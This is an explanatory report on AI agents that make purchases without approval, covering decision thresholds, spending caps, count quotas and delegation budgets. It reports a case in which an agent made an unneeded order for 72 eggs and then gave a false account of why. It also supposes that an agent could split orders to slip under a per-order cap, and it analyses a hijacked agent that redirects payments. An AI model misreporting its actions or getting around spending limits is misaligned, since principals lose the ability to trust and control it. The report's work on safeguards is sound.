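# Spending limits, audit trails and error budgets for AI agents that buy and act without approval

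## What it means to let an AI agent buy on its own

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps to reach it, and carries them out through other software, such as a browser, an email account or a company's ordering system. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini. An agent that buys things spends the money of a person or organisation, called its principal. The principal can review and approve each purchase, or can give the agent standing authority, which is permission granted once, in advance, for a whole class of purchases.

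To pay, an agent needs a payment credential, meaning anything that a shop or bank accepts as grounds for taking money from an account. Examples include a card number with its expiry date and security code, or a logged-in shopping account with a saved card. A newer form is the payment token, which works as a substitute card. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which uses these tokens, in November 2026. After the user approves a purchase, the card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026). Neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card. This protects the card number from theft, but it doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing with a valid token.

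### Three agents with standing authority

A household agent whose owner has told it to "keep me stocked" estimates from the family's past orders when the coffee will run out, and orders more. A factory agent reads vibration and temperature sensors on a pump and forecasts that a bearing will fail within three weeks. The supplier needs ten days to deliver, so the agent orders the bearing today. An office agent manages software licences, domain names and service contracts. Before they lapse, it renews the ones that staff still seem to use.

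All three act before anyone has asked, on a predicted need, which is a forecast that something will fail or that somebody will want it. A purchase that goes through with no human there to approve it is an unattended purchase ("human not present", in the language of payment protocols). The instructions differ in how much they leave open. A factory can name the part and the approved supplier, while "keep me stocked" leaves the brand, price and quantity open, and colleagues in an office may disagree about whether they still want a service.

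Simple versions of the household case are older than today's agents. Amazon (2022) dates its Smart Reorders programme to 2019. Connected devices report their supplies, such as the batteries in a security sensor or the detergent pods in a dishwasher, and Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, either warns the owner or places the order, but never both. According to Amazon's *What Are Low Supply Notifications & Smart Reorders?*, connecting a compatible printer turns on the warnings, and activating automatic reorders turns them off. The Dash Smart Shelf, which senses how much of a product is left, reorders automatically unless the owner changes the setting to a reminder, according to Amazon's *Change Dash Smart Shelf Reorder Settings*. An owner who never changes the default settings therefore still approves purchases of printer ink, but not of the product on the shelf.

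These systems leave the software very little to decide. For Dash Replenishment, the service behind the reorders, Amazon and the device's maker work out the reorder threshold and the list of suitable supplies. The customer chooses the products, and the software decides only when to order them. The customer gets an email when an order goes out. An AI agent with a loose instruction may also decide the item, quantity, seller and price, and it could get any of them wrong.

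### Able, authorised, wanted

People who argue about agents and money often conflate three questions: whether the agent is technically able to pay, whether the principal has authorised it to pay, and whether the principal would have wanted this particular purchase. The answers differ more often than one might expect.

An agent may be able to make a purchase without being authorised to. For example, if someone asks an agent to compare flight prices in a browser that has a saved card, the agent can buy a ticket even though nobody gave it permission.

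An agent may also have permission to buy something but be unable to complete the purchase. Constantin reported that United Airlines said in November 2026 it would block agents from booking, and that Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its site. Other shops may block agents unintentionally, and fraud systems sometimes flag an agent's legitimate purchase as fraud and decline it.

The awkward case is a purchase that the agent had permission to make but the principal did not want. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also founded an AI company, writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Wagman imagines an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from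 the airline's own agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The spending stays within the budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

Software can instantly check a price against a limit, but it has no comparable test for whether a family would put up with a 40-minute drive to the beach. Some of these purchases are also overreach, meaning the agent goes further than the principal would have allowed without being asked. The nonrefundable fare is probably one, since many people would let an agent book a flight but still expect it to ask before making a commitment they can't undo. A spending limit does not catch this, because the fare is below the limit.

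### Four outcomes, and the wrong order

When an agent acts on a predicted need, or decides against acting, there are four possible results.

| | The need was real | The need was not there |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent ordered** | Needed and ordered | Unneeded order |
| **The agent did not order** | Missed need | Rightly left alone |

In the factory, the agent makes an unneeded order if it buys a bearing for a pump that would have run for another two years, and it misses a need if a pump stops when there is no spare in the building. Engineers who work with alarms call these errors false alarms and missed detections. The two are rarely equally harmful. An extra bag of coffee costs a few pounds and someone eventually drinks it, whereas a lapsed domain name can take a company's website offline.

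Unneeded orders often have ordinary causes, such as incomplete data. Some devices in Amazon's programme measure only how much they consume, not what is in the cupboard. Amazon tells device makers that customers who buy supplies elsewhere can update the household inventory through Alexa. A customer who buys dishwasher pods at the supermarket and forgets to update the inventory may well get a second box, even though nothing has malfunctioned and the forecast was reasonable given the data available.

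A wrong order is one where the agent gets the item, supplier, price or terms wrong, whether or not the need was real. This is a separate failure that the table does not cover. For example, the pump may need a bearing, but the agent orders one that does not fit, or orders the right one at three times the usual price from an unvetted seller. Measuring only the forecasts will miss these errors, because an accurate forecast can still lead to a useless order.

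Some outcomes are also easier to see than others. An unneeded order leaves an invoice and a box, but a missed need doesn't appear in the purchase records, and people discover it when, for example, the coffee runs out. It can also be hard to confirm that an order was needed, because once fitters have replaced a bearing early, nobody finds out whether the old one would have failed. Assessing how well an agent predicts therefore requires a record of the forecasts it didn't act on, as well as a list of its purchases.

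### Agent purchasing in late 2026

OpenAI has tried twice to let people buy through ChatGPT. It released Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it. By March 2026 it had introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). The second attempt, ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and opened it first to adult Pro subscribers in the United States.

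ChatGPT Wallet does not give an AI agent standing authority to buy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase gets a security check. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. OpenAI expects to eventually let users delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or periods, according to a Reuters story published in Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

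Google followed four days later, announcing that the Gemini assistant's task mode had become free in six countries, with further features starting in the US (Woodward, *Put Gemini to work for you*, 2026). Users can set a hard spending cap at the outset, and Google designed Gemini to pause for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy" (Newsroom America, *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*, 2026). *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that a new Wallet page lists what a user has bought through Gemini. Google concedes that the agent still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the last click to the user (Rijo, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, 2026). The cap is a second safeguard while a person confirms each purchase, and it would matter much more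 without that confirmation.

The underlying payment systems are further along than these two products. A payment protocol is a shared set of rules and message formats that an agent, a shop and a payment company use to complete a purchase. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 with more than 60 partners. A Google executive said the aim was to "capture the intent of the buyer" when the human is absent, according to Axios' *Google's new plan to build trust in AI agents as personal shoppers* (2025). Version 0.2 added explicit support for unattended purchases. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale, following instructions the user authorised earlier. AP2 stores these instructions in signed digital records called mandates. Gemini pays through AP2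 but still asks the buyer for approval.

Some shopping products now buy without asking the customer to approve the purchase. A customer can tell Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's shopping assistant, to buy a pair of headphones when they are 30% off. According to Amazon, the assistant then checks the price regularly and, when it reaches the target, completes the purchase with the customer's default payment method. This works only for Prime members and for items that Amazon fulfils itself, according to Techlicious. PYMNTS's *Google Builds a Cart That Shops While You Sleep* describes Google's Universal Cart, which holds goods from several merchants and can also check out as soon as the shopper's conditions are met.

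Amazon is more careful with household staples. Alexa's Scheduled Actions can research pet food or paper towels every month and put them in the cart, but the customer reviews the cart and checks out. With price-triggered purchases and sensor reorders, a person has already chosen the product and the software chooses when to buy it. When the software can also choose the product, as with Scheduled Actions, ChatGPT Wallet and Gemini's tasks, a person still gives the final approval. An agent with standing authority to "keep me stocked" would choose both the product and the time without final approval, which is a bigger step than the launch announcements make it sound.

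Wagman thinks the approval step will not last and should not, since an agent that has to ask every time is just a faster checkout button. The experts in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* are warier and advise people to think twice before handing over a credit card. Wagman's point is strong for the ticket sale, where waiting for approval defeats the purpose, but weaker for a weekly grocery order, where checking the cart takes only a few seconds.

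A glance may not achieve much, though. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reported that Matt Smith, an investor, gave an agent a photograph of a shopping list and received 72 eggs that were not on it. The agent told him the four cartons were "in the cart you checked out", so it seems that Smith approved the purchase without noticing them. When Smith asked for a reason, the agent replied that it could find no note explaining the number, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, though there was no such line. The evidence is one man's screenshot and the stakes were low, but an unneeded order apparently passed a human check, and nobody could establish afterwards why it had happened.

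### Limits, records and the two older practices

A principal who stops approving each purchase has three main controls left. A spending limit caps what the agent may commit, either per order or in total over a period. An audit trail lets an outsider reconstruct what the principal authorised, what the agent saw and did, and what resulted. An error budget is the amount of error the principal agrees in advance to tolerate over a period, with a stated consequence if the agent uses it up, such as going back to approving every purchase.

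Agents that buy unattended are too new to have much of a track record, but two older practices have dealt with parts of the same problem. One is maintenance forecasting, which uses models to monitor machines and raise an alarm before something breaks. Engineers have long had to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch one real failure. The same choice arises with buying agents, where a false alarm leads to an unneeded order instead of a wasted inspection, and a missed failure corresponds to a missed need.

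The other is the control of purchasing fraud. Organisations have for decades given employees standing authority to buy, through company cards and signing limits, and auditors have studied how people get round the rules. One classic method is the split purchase, where a buyer divides a purchase into several so that each stays under the limit. Segregation of duties, a classic defence, means that no single person or system may request, approve, receive and pay for the same purchase.

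Both kinds of lesson apply to an AI agent. Its forecasts, like a vibration alarm, will be wrong at some rate and without any motive. Its behaviour around a limit may be more like the employee's. An agent that has to buy a £900 part under a £500 limit on each order might split the purchase into two orders, even with no dishonest intent. An employee might do this a few times a month, but an agent could do it hundreds of times before anyone opens the card statement.

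## The theory of when to order, ask or wait

A buying agent works from forecasts, which give it probabilities. If it estimates a 30% chance that a pump will fail this month, it must still decide whether to order a bearing. How sure it should be before ordering depends on the cost of buying a bearing it doesn't need and the cost of not having one when the pump fails. Doctors and software designers worked out the arithmetic for similar decisions in their fields decades ago. It is easy to apply to purchasing, though some of its assumptions don't hold there.

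### Ordering or waiting

Let *p* be the probability that the need is real, *a* the cost of an unneeded order and *m* the cost of a missed need. An agent that orders loses *a* if there was no need, so its average loss is (1 − *p*)*a*. An agent that waits loses *m* if the need was real, so its average loss is *pm*. Ordering is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *pm*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *a*/(*a* + *m*)

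A factory with 200 pumps might lose $150 in handling and storage on each unneeded bearing, and $3,000 in production each time a pump stops with no spare in the building. The threshold for ordering is then 150/3,150, or 4.8%, so the agent should order a bearing when the forecast chance of needing it is 5%, even though 19 out of 20 such orders will be unneeded.

Suppose a shopper's agent is considering a $400 jacket in a sale with no returns. If the agent buys it and the shopper doesn't want it, $400 is wasted. If the agent waits and the shopper does want it, the shopper pays $20 more later. The agent should therefore buy only if the chance that the shopper wants the jacket is above 400/420, or about 95%. If the shop accepted returns, and sending the jacket back cost $10 in time and postage, that threshold would fall to 10/30, or about 33%, so a return policy can matter more than a better forecast.

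Both *a* and *m* are differences, which makes them easy to get wrong. Neither should include the price of a bearing that the factory does need, because the factory will pay it sooner or later. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found this kind of mistake in a German loan dataset. The published costs were 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. But a bank that refuses a loan ends up with the same money whoever the applicant was, so the two refusals can't have different costs. The published figures counted the profit missed by refusing a good customer as a cost of 1, but didn't credit that profit when the bank made the loan and earned it.

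Elkan's general threshold uses the costs of all four outcomes. It equals the extra cost of acting when there is no need, divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of not acting when there is a need.

### Adding a question

Suppose the agent can also ask someone who always answers correctly, at a cost of *c* whatever the value of *p*. Asking beats waiting when *pm* > *c*, which means *p* > *c*/*m*. It beats ordering when (1 − *p*)*a* > *c*, which means *p* < 1 − *c*/*a*. The agent should wait when *p* is below *c*/*m*, ask between the two values, and order without asking above 1 − *c*/*a*.

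If a question takes up $30 of a supervisor's time, the agent should leave a pump alone when the probability is below 1%, ask between 1% and 80%, and order without asking only above 80%. If it could not ask, it would order above 4.8%. Asking stops being worthwhile only when the cost of a question, *c*, exceeds *am*/(*a* + *m*), which is $143 for the pumps and $19 for the jacket. If a phone notification takes up $1 worth of the shopper's attention, the agent should buy the jacket without asking only above 99.75%.

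The upper threshold doesn't depend on *m*, the cost of a missed need, which is often the hardest figure to estimate. An agent that can ask therefore doesn't need to know *m* to decide when to order alone.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived the same three zones for doctors, who can withhold treatment, run a test or treat at once. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied them to LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing at low probabilities, asked at middle ones and went ahead with the appointment at high ones. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that a threshold set by hand still implies values for the outcomes. A manager who lets an agent order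 bearings without asking when the probability that they are needed reaches 80% is treating a question as a fifth as bad as an unneeded order, or a twentieth as bad if the threshold is 95%.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative, adds a fourth option, which is to prepare a draft that the user can reject, as Alexa's Scheduled Actions do. The survey also keeps authorisation out of the cost calculation. An agent without permission may ask for it but may not order, however large the expected saving, and a history of accepted suggestions doesn't count as permission.

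Approvers sometimes give wrong answers, and a tired one may barely read the question. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models a robot choosing a repair, with a penalty of 10 units for a wrong repair and 3 for asking a question. With perfect answers, the robot should act alone when it is more than 70% confident in its repair. If answers are sometimes unhelpful or wrong, the threshold drops to 59%. Raising the penalty for asking to 6 units lowers it to 24%, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

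*Value of Information* (2026) applies the same test to language-model agents, arguing that they should ask only when the expected improvement in the result justifies the user's time and effort. But *c* is also harder to estimate than it looks, because it depends on who else needs the user's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several purchasing agents that share one manager. Each agent lacks a specification and can search old orders for it, do other work, or ask. If the manager is free half the time and two agents are stuck, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average. That delay should count towards the other agent's *c*, but an agent that considers only its own task leaves it out and tends to ask too often. Across 864 simulated cases, a policy that counted these delays had average costs 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask.

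In the same model, an agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because it can carry on while it waits. In one example, the chance that the manager had to answer rose from 50% to 75% when the agent had one more unit of work, and this was still the cheapest policy. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor way to judge it. For the pumps, $30 is reasonable if the supervisor gets a dozen questions a month, but probably too low if forty other agents are asking as well.

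### Rare failures and frequent alarms

The agent needs a probability to compare with these thresholds, and an alarm alone doesn't provide one. Suppose 4 of the 200 pumps need a bearing each month, and the monitoring model catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the healthy pumps. That produces about 13 alarms a month, 3.6 correct (90% of 4) and 9.8 false (5% of 196), so only 27% are correct. Healthy pumps outnumber failing ones by 49 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among them produces more alarms than the real failures do.

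| Policy | Unneeded orders | Missed needs | Questions | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never order | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Order on every alarm | $1,470 | $1,200 | $0 | $2,670 |
| Ask on every alarm | $0 | $1,200 | $402 | $1,602 |
| Ask about every pump | $0 | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Order for every pump | $29,400 | $0 | $0 | $29,400 |

Ordering on every alarm costs less than a quarter as much as doing nothing, even though nearly three in four of the orders are unneeded. Asking first saves roughly another $1,070. When an alarm has a 27% chance of being correct, ordering without asking has an expected loss of about $110 (73% of $150), so asking is better as long as it costs less than that. If a question costs $30, ordering without asking is justified only when at least 80% of the agent's alarms are correct. At the same catch rate, that requires a false-alarm rate below 0.5%,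 or less than one false alarm a month among 196 healthy pumps.

These figures also depend on how often pumps fail. Suppose the factory overhauls its pumps and real needs drop from four a month to one every two months. If the model is as accurate as before, only about 4% of its alarms will be right. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so ordering on every alarm will cost more than never ordering. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one failure rate to another. It works if the pattern of sensor readings from failing pumps is the same as before the overhaul, and the pattern from healthy pumps is too.

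*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how high the false-alarm rate can be for simulated robot arms, where an alarm stops the attempt and starts a new one. For the pump agent, ordering on every alarm became as expensive as never ordering at a false-alarm rate of about 37%. For the robots, the limit was only 2.0% to 3.3%, even with an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately. The robots' limit is low because stopping a doomed attempt saves only the rest of that attempt, whereas a false alarm leads to a reset and a fresh start. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on standard accuracy and timing measures, but none of the 15 comparisons that weighed the losses from acting on the alarms against the losses from ignoring them. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing those losses, since 5% is acceptable for the pumps but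 too high for the robots.

### Cost models in recent maintenance research

Dhande, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance*, put a false alarm at $500, a planned repair at $5,000 and a missed failure at $25,000. They describe this as a ratio of 50 to 1, but the ratio for setting a threshold is 40 to 1. A failure the model catches still costs $5,000 to repair, so catching it saves $20,000. Elkan's formula then gives a threshold of 500/20,500, or 2.4%. This mistake is harder to make with *Risk or Replace* (2026), which defines the cost of a failure as the planned replacement plus an extra amount. If the component needs replacing either way, only the extra amount belongs in *m*.

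Dhande and colleagues tested eight models on 2,000 machines, of which 66 failed. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, led to the lowest costs. It caught 96% of the failures, but only 24% of its alarms were right, much like the pump example. It still cut costs by 71% compared with waiting for breakdowns. Another model, LightGBM, raised a third fewer false alarms but missed about six failures instead of two, and cost about $29,000 more.

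Choosing the threshold by cost didn't always help. For logistic regression, the simplest real model in the test, it raised the total cost from $796,600 to $813,000. The ordinary version already gave extra weight to the rare failures, so there was probably little left to gain. The machine data are synthetic and the researchers call the costs "representative estimates", so any savings are hypothetical.

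*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to sorting cybersecurity alerts. It treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%.

Wang, Li and Shi (2026), in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, compared bearing-fault detectors across a range of possible costs for false alarms and missed faults. Their own detector missed 29% of the faulty stretches of vibration data and raised almost no false alarms. Its closest rival missed 26% but raised more false alarms. The two were within a point of each other on a standard accuracy score, but the new detector is cheaper whenever a false alarm costs more than about half as much as a missed fault. The rival would therefore suit the pumps better, because ordering an unneeded bearing costs a twentieth as much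 as missing one that is needed. An agent buying jackets would want something like the new detector, since an unwanted jacket costs twenty times as much as a missed one. The researchers call their cost model illustrative because it counts each stretch of data separately, whereas real costs depend on when the first alarm comes.

All of these models treat the decision as a single choice, but an agent that keeps monitoring can also wait and look again. In *Two-stage monitoring design and budgeted condition-based maintenance for LED lighting systems*, Shi, Truong-Ba and colleagues (2026) simulated 76 office lights over 50 years. Their policy replaced a light when its predicted chance of failing before the next visit passed a threshold. With 16 light readings per visit, the best threshold was 13%. At that threshold, slightly more than half of the replaced lights would have lasted until the next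 visit.

They then made the timing of failures about four times less certain and left the costs alone. The best threshold fell to 3%, and the total cost doubled. The simple formula bases the threshold only on costs, so its threshold would not have changed. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) similarly found that the best warning threshold varied by sensor and with the ratio of direct to indirect costs. A principal who sets one threshold for everything an agent buys is therefore likely to get it wrong for most items, and should lean towards ordering earlier where running out is expensive and the timing is hard to predict.

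### Where an unneeded order differs from a false alarm

After a maintenance alarm, a technician often inspects the machine and can find that nothing is wrong before anyone spends much. An agent that orders without approval skips this inspection. A false-alarm cost taken from maintenance may cover little more than the inspection, so using it for *a* would set the threshold too low.

Alarms also have no equivalent of ordering the wrong item. Suppose the agent picks the wrong bearing with probability *w*, and nobody notices until the pump stops. A wrong order then costs the factory both *a* and *m*, and the threshold for ordering rather than waiting rises to *a*/((*a* + *m*)(1 − *w*)). If *w* is 10%, the pump threshold rises only from 4.8% to 5.3%. For the jacket, any *w* above 4.8% raises the threshold above 100%, so the agent should never buy it unasked.

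The effect is much larger when the agent can ask. Even if the need is certain, ordering without asking has an expected cost of *w*(*a* + *m*). For the pumps, this exceeds $30 if more than about 1% of orders would be wrong. Above that rate, the agent should never order without asking, however good its forecasts, provided the supervisor would spot the wrong part.

The thresholds also assume that the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the needs it rates at 30% turn out to be real. If the agent reports an 85% chance that a need is real when the true chance is 50%, it orders without asking and loses $75 on average, when asking would have cost $30. If it reports 0.5% when the true chance is 5%, it waits and loses $150 on average.

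*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that, given enough data, applying a threshold to a model's probabilities gives the best decisions if the model can represent the true probabilities. If it can't, this method is no longer the best. Elkan recommends finding the threshold by trial for a common type of model that usually ranks cases in the right order but gives probabilities that are too extreme. A factory with years of sensor readings can do this, but a household that orders coffee twice a month would need years to collect enough cases.

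Sellers are a bigger problem because they try to make their goods look necessary, and none of the maintenance models includes anyone who profits from a false alarm. The 5% false-alarm rate depends on the pumps and the sensors, so it doesn't change when the agent starts acting on the alarms. But a seller who learns that an agent buys above some threshold can add countdown timers and low-stock warnings until the agent's estimate passes it. If such tactics doubled the false alarms in the pump example, the monthly cost of ordering on every alarm would rise from $2,670 to $4,140. It would probably rise further in practice, because sellers have the most reason to create false alarms for the goods with the highest margins.

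The costs can also be hard to estimate. A factory can look up what an hour of lost production is worth, but few families know what running out of coffee costs them. If a stopped pump cost $300 instead of $3,000, the threshold without asking would be 33%, and an alarm that is right 27% of the time would no longer justify an order.

Costs also vary from one purchase to the next. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The bank earns 2% if it approves a legitimate payment and loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. Elkan's *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) describes methods for cases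 where software has to estimate both the costs and the probabilities. A buying agent with a loose instruction usually has to estimate both.

Finally, the error rates used in all these calculations are hard to measure because it is hard to check whether an order was needed. Shi and colleagues could count premature replacements only because they had simulated what each light would have done if left in place, and they note that the maintenance policy never has this information. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored saved states of their simulated robots and ran them forward 128,340 times to learn whether stepping in had helped, but a real factory can't be returned to an earlier state to make the same check.

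A principal could hold back some orders at random and see what happens. This is fine for coffee, but on a 27% pump alarm, holding back would cost about $700 more on average than ordering. Having a fitter examine each old bearing is cheaper, but works only for goods that wear out visibly. The formula also leaves out a benefit of asking, since a reliable answer records whether the forecast was right. An agent that no longer has to ask stops collecting these answers when its principal most needs to know its error rate.

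## The theory of spending limits

The thresholds for ordering, asking and waiting depend on the agent's probabilities being accurate, which few principals can check. A spending limit works even when the probabilities are wrong. An agent that can spend at most $500 can waste at most $500, however accurate its forecasts are. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends having both a confidence threshold, which sets how sure the agent must be, and a ceiling, which limits the damage one wrong action can do.

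Spending limits don't keep an agent from missing necessary purchases, and they can cause it to miss them. A factory agent with a $500 limit can't buy a $900 bearing, however strong the evidence that the pump will fail.

### What each kind of limit bounds

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per order | The loss on any one order | The number of orders |
| Cumulative cap | Total spending over a period | How fast the agent spends it |
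| Count quota | The number of orders, or of changes to orders | The size of each one |
| Permitted suppliers and categories | Who gets the money, and for what kind of goods | Price, quantity and need |
| Expiry date | How long the agent can start new purchases | Payments already on their way |
| Reversibility rule | Money the principal can't get back | The cost and trouble of returns |
| Delegation limit | How far authority can pass to other agents | What those agents buy |

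A per-order cap is the most familiar spending limit, but it fails easily on its own. Under a $5,000 cap, an agent can place twenty orders of $4,900 and spend $98,000. Human buyers sometimes deliberately split purchases to get around a cap, but an agent could spend the same total by acting on twenty separate forecasts that each seemed reasonable.

A cumulative cap of $25,000 a month would stop this agent after five orders, since a sixth would take the total from $24,500 to $29,400. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents that buy access to online services, enforces a cumulative cap by day. It adds each new amount to what the agent has already spent that day and blocks the request if the sum is over the daily budget. A quota of five orders a month would also keep spending under $25,000, but only together with the $5,000 cap.

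How much an agent can spend also depends on when the limit resets and when the agent's authority expires. If a $25,000 monthly cap resets on the first, an agent can spend $25,000 on 31 March and another $25,000 the next day, which a rolling 30-day cap would prevent. A limit of $500 a day allows $182,500 a year if the authority never expires, but $15,000 if it expires after 30 days.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system that combines most of these limits. It checks the amount, the recipient, the time of day and the balance that would remain, and tracks total spending over a rolling day, a rolling week and a calendar month. Wang points out that an agent could still spend its whole daily budget within seconds of the start of permitted hours. A daily cap should therefore be an amount the principal can afford to lose before noticing the loss.

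The effect of a limit also depends on how it combines with others. In AESP, a payment goes through if any one of the agent's active policies permits it, so adding a stricter policy has no effect unless the principal removes the old one. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a payment to satisfy every constraint that applies to it.

*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, distinguishes limits on a single transaction from limits that depend on what the agent has done before. A per-order cap can be checked from the order alone, but a cap on total spending or on the number of transactions requires a running total, which can be wrong or out of date, especially when several agents share it.

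### Amount caps and count quotas

A limit on the number of actions sometimes works better than a limit on the amount of money spent. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a finance agent that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units.

Each of the four payments has two possible recipients, the original one and an alternative. The payer approves both in advance, adds a rule that at most one payment may go to its alternative, and then leaves the agent to work alone. This allows five plans: no change, or a change to any one of the four payments. Somebody later chooses one of these plans, but the payments fall due before the payment system can verify which one was chosen. In the meantime, all eight possible payments are validly authorised. The analysis assumes that an attacker has taken over the agent.

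Suppose the chosen plan redirects the 12-unit payment and leaves the other three alone. The payer could try to enforce the rule with a cap on the total amount redirected, which would have to be at least 12 units to allow this plan. But three redirected payments of 4 units also add up to 12. The attacker can therefore redirect all three small payments and send the large one to its original recipient, who should no longer get it, so all 24 units go to the wrong people.

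A count quota instead allows one redirected payment of any size. The attacker can still send the 12 units to the old recipient but can redirect only one small payment of 4 units, so the worst case is 12 + 4 = 16 units.

No other control can keep the loss below 16 units without either blocking an approved plan or having timely information about which plan is current. The approved plan that redirects only the second payment sends 12 units to the original recipient of the large payment and 4 units to an alternative recipient. The system must allow these payments if that plan is the chosen one. But if the chosen plan is the one that redirects the large payment, the same payments send 16 units to the wrong recipients. The system can't accept the payments in one case and refuse them in the other, because the requests it receives are identical. A trusted message naming the current plan before the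 payments were due would let the system refuse every wrong payment and reduce the loss to zero.

The same reasoning works for any batch in which up to *q* payments may change recipient but not amount. Let *H* be the sum of the *q* largest payments, and *S* the sum of the next *q* largest. Let *K* be the largest total that any of the payments outside the top *q* can make without exceeding *H*. The worst cases are:

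- with an amount cap: *H* + *K*
- with a count quota: *H* + *S*

In the example, *H* and *K* are both 12 and *S* is 4. The quota helps when several small payments fit into the room that the cap has to leave for a large one. If all payments are equal, or if half or more of them may change, the two controls give the same result.

The example is also as favourable to the quota as a batch of four can be. Zheng and colleagues prove that the largest possible reduction is (*n* − 2*q*)/(2(*n* − *q*)) for *n* payments. With four payments and one change this is a third, exactly the drop from 24 to 16. On more varied amounts, the gains were smaller:

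| Source of the amounts | Payments per batch | Changes allowed | Reduction in worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bank transfers | 16 to 64 | A quarter | 16.23–16.88% |
| Catalogue of payment test cases | 16 to 64 | A quarter | 10.12–12.52% |
| Simulated bank transfers | 4 | One | 8.20% |
| Test cases in their original sequences | Varied | One | 2.69% |
| Simulated bank transfers | 64 | One | 1.32% |
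| Catalogue of payment test cases | 64 | One | 0.58% |

These are calculated worst cases, and the researchers invented the recipients and the permitted changes. They disclose that they tried more batch sizes and quotas after early results showed small gains, so the 16% figures are a poor guide to what a typical company would save. They also ran one batch of eight payments through real wallet software with test money. Both controls completed all 37 approved plans, and the quota cut the worst loss by 13.74%.

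An ordinary count limit, set correctly, works as well as ActWithin, so a principal can get the same benefit with little effort. A company that lets its agent switch suppliers when something is out of stock could cap the amount and also limit the agent to one switch a month. The count limit matters most when one order is much larger than the rest. Checking the current plan before paying is still better when the deadline allows it.

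### Passing authority to other agents

An agent often hands part of its work to other agents, which may do the same. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives each chain of agents a budget with six ceilings, which cover the number of hand-offs, the total potential damage, the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of domains and the cost of computing. Each ceiling can fall at a hand-off but never rise. An agent also inherits a record of what the agents above it have used.

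By default, each hand-off cuts the ceiling on potential damage to 70% of its previous value. The same rule would also work for money, which isn't one of the six ceilings. Suppose the first agent has a $10,000 limit and has spent $3,000. The next agent's limit is $7,000, but the $3,000 counts against it, so it can spend $4,000. If later agents spend nothing before handing the work on, the third can spend $1,900 ($4,900 minus $3,000) and the fourth $430. Muruaga proves that an agent's potential for damage never exceeds that of the agent above it, so an attacker who takes over the fourth agent gains little.

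The proof compares each agent with the one above it, and a shrinking limit alone doesn't control what several agents spend in total. An agent with $4,000 left could give three others a limit of $3,000 each. Each limit is below $4,000, but together they allow $9,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) makes the same point about permissions that shrink as they pass from agent to agent. Two agents can hold the same permission when only enough is left for one of them to use it.

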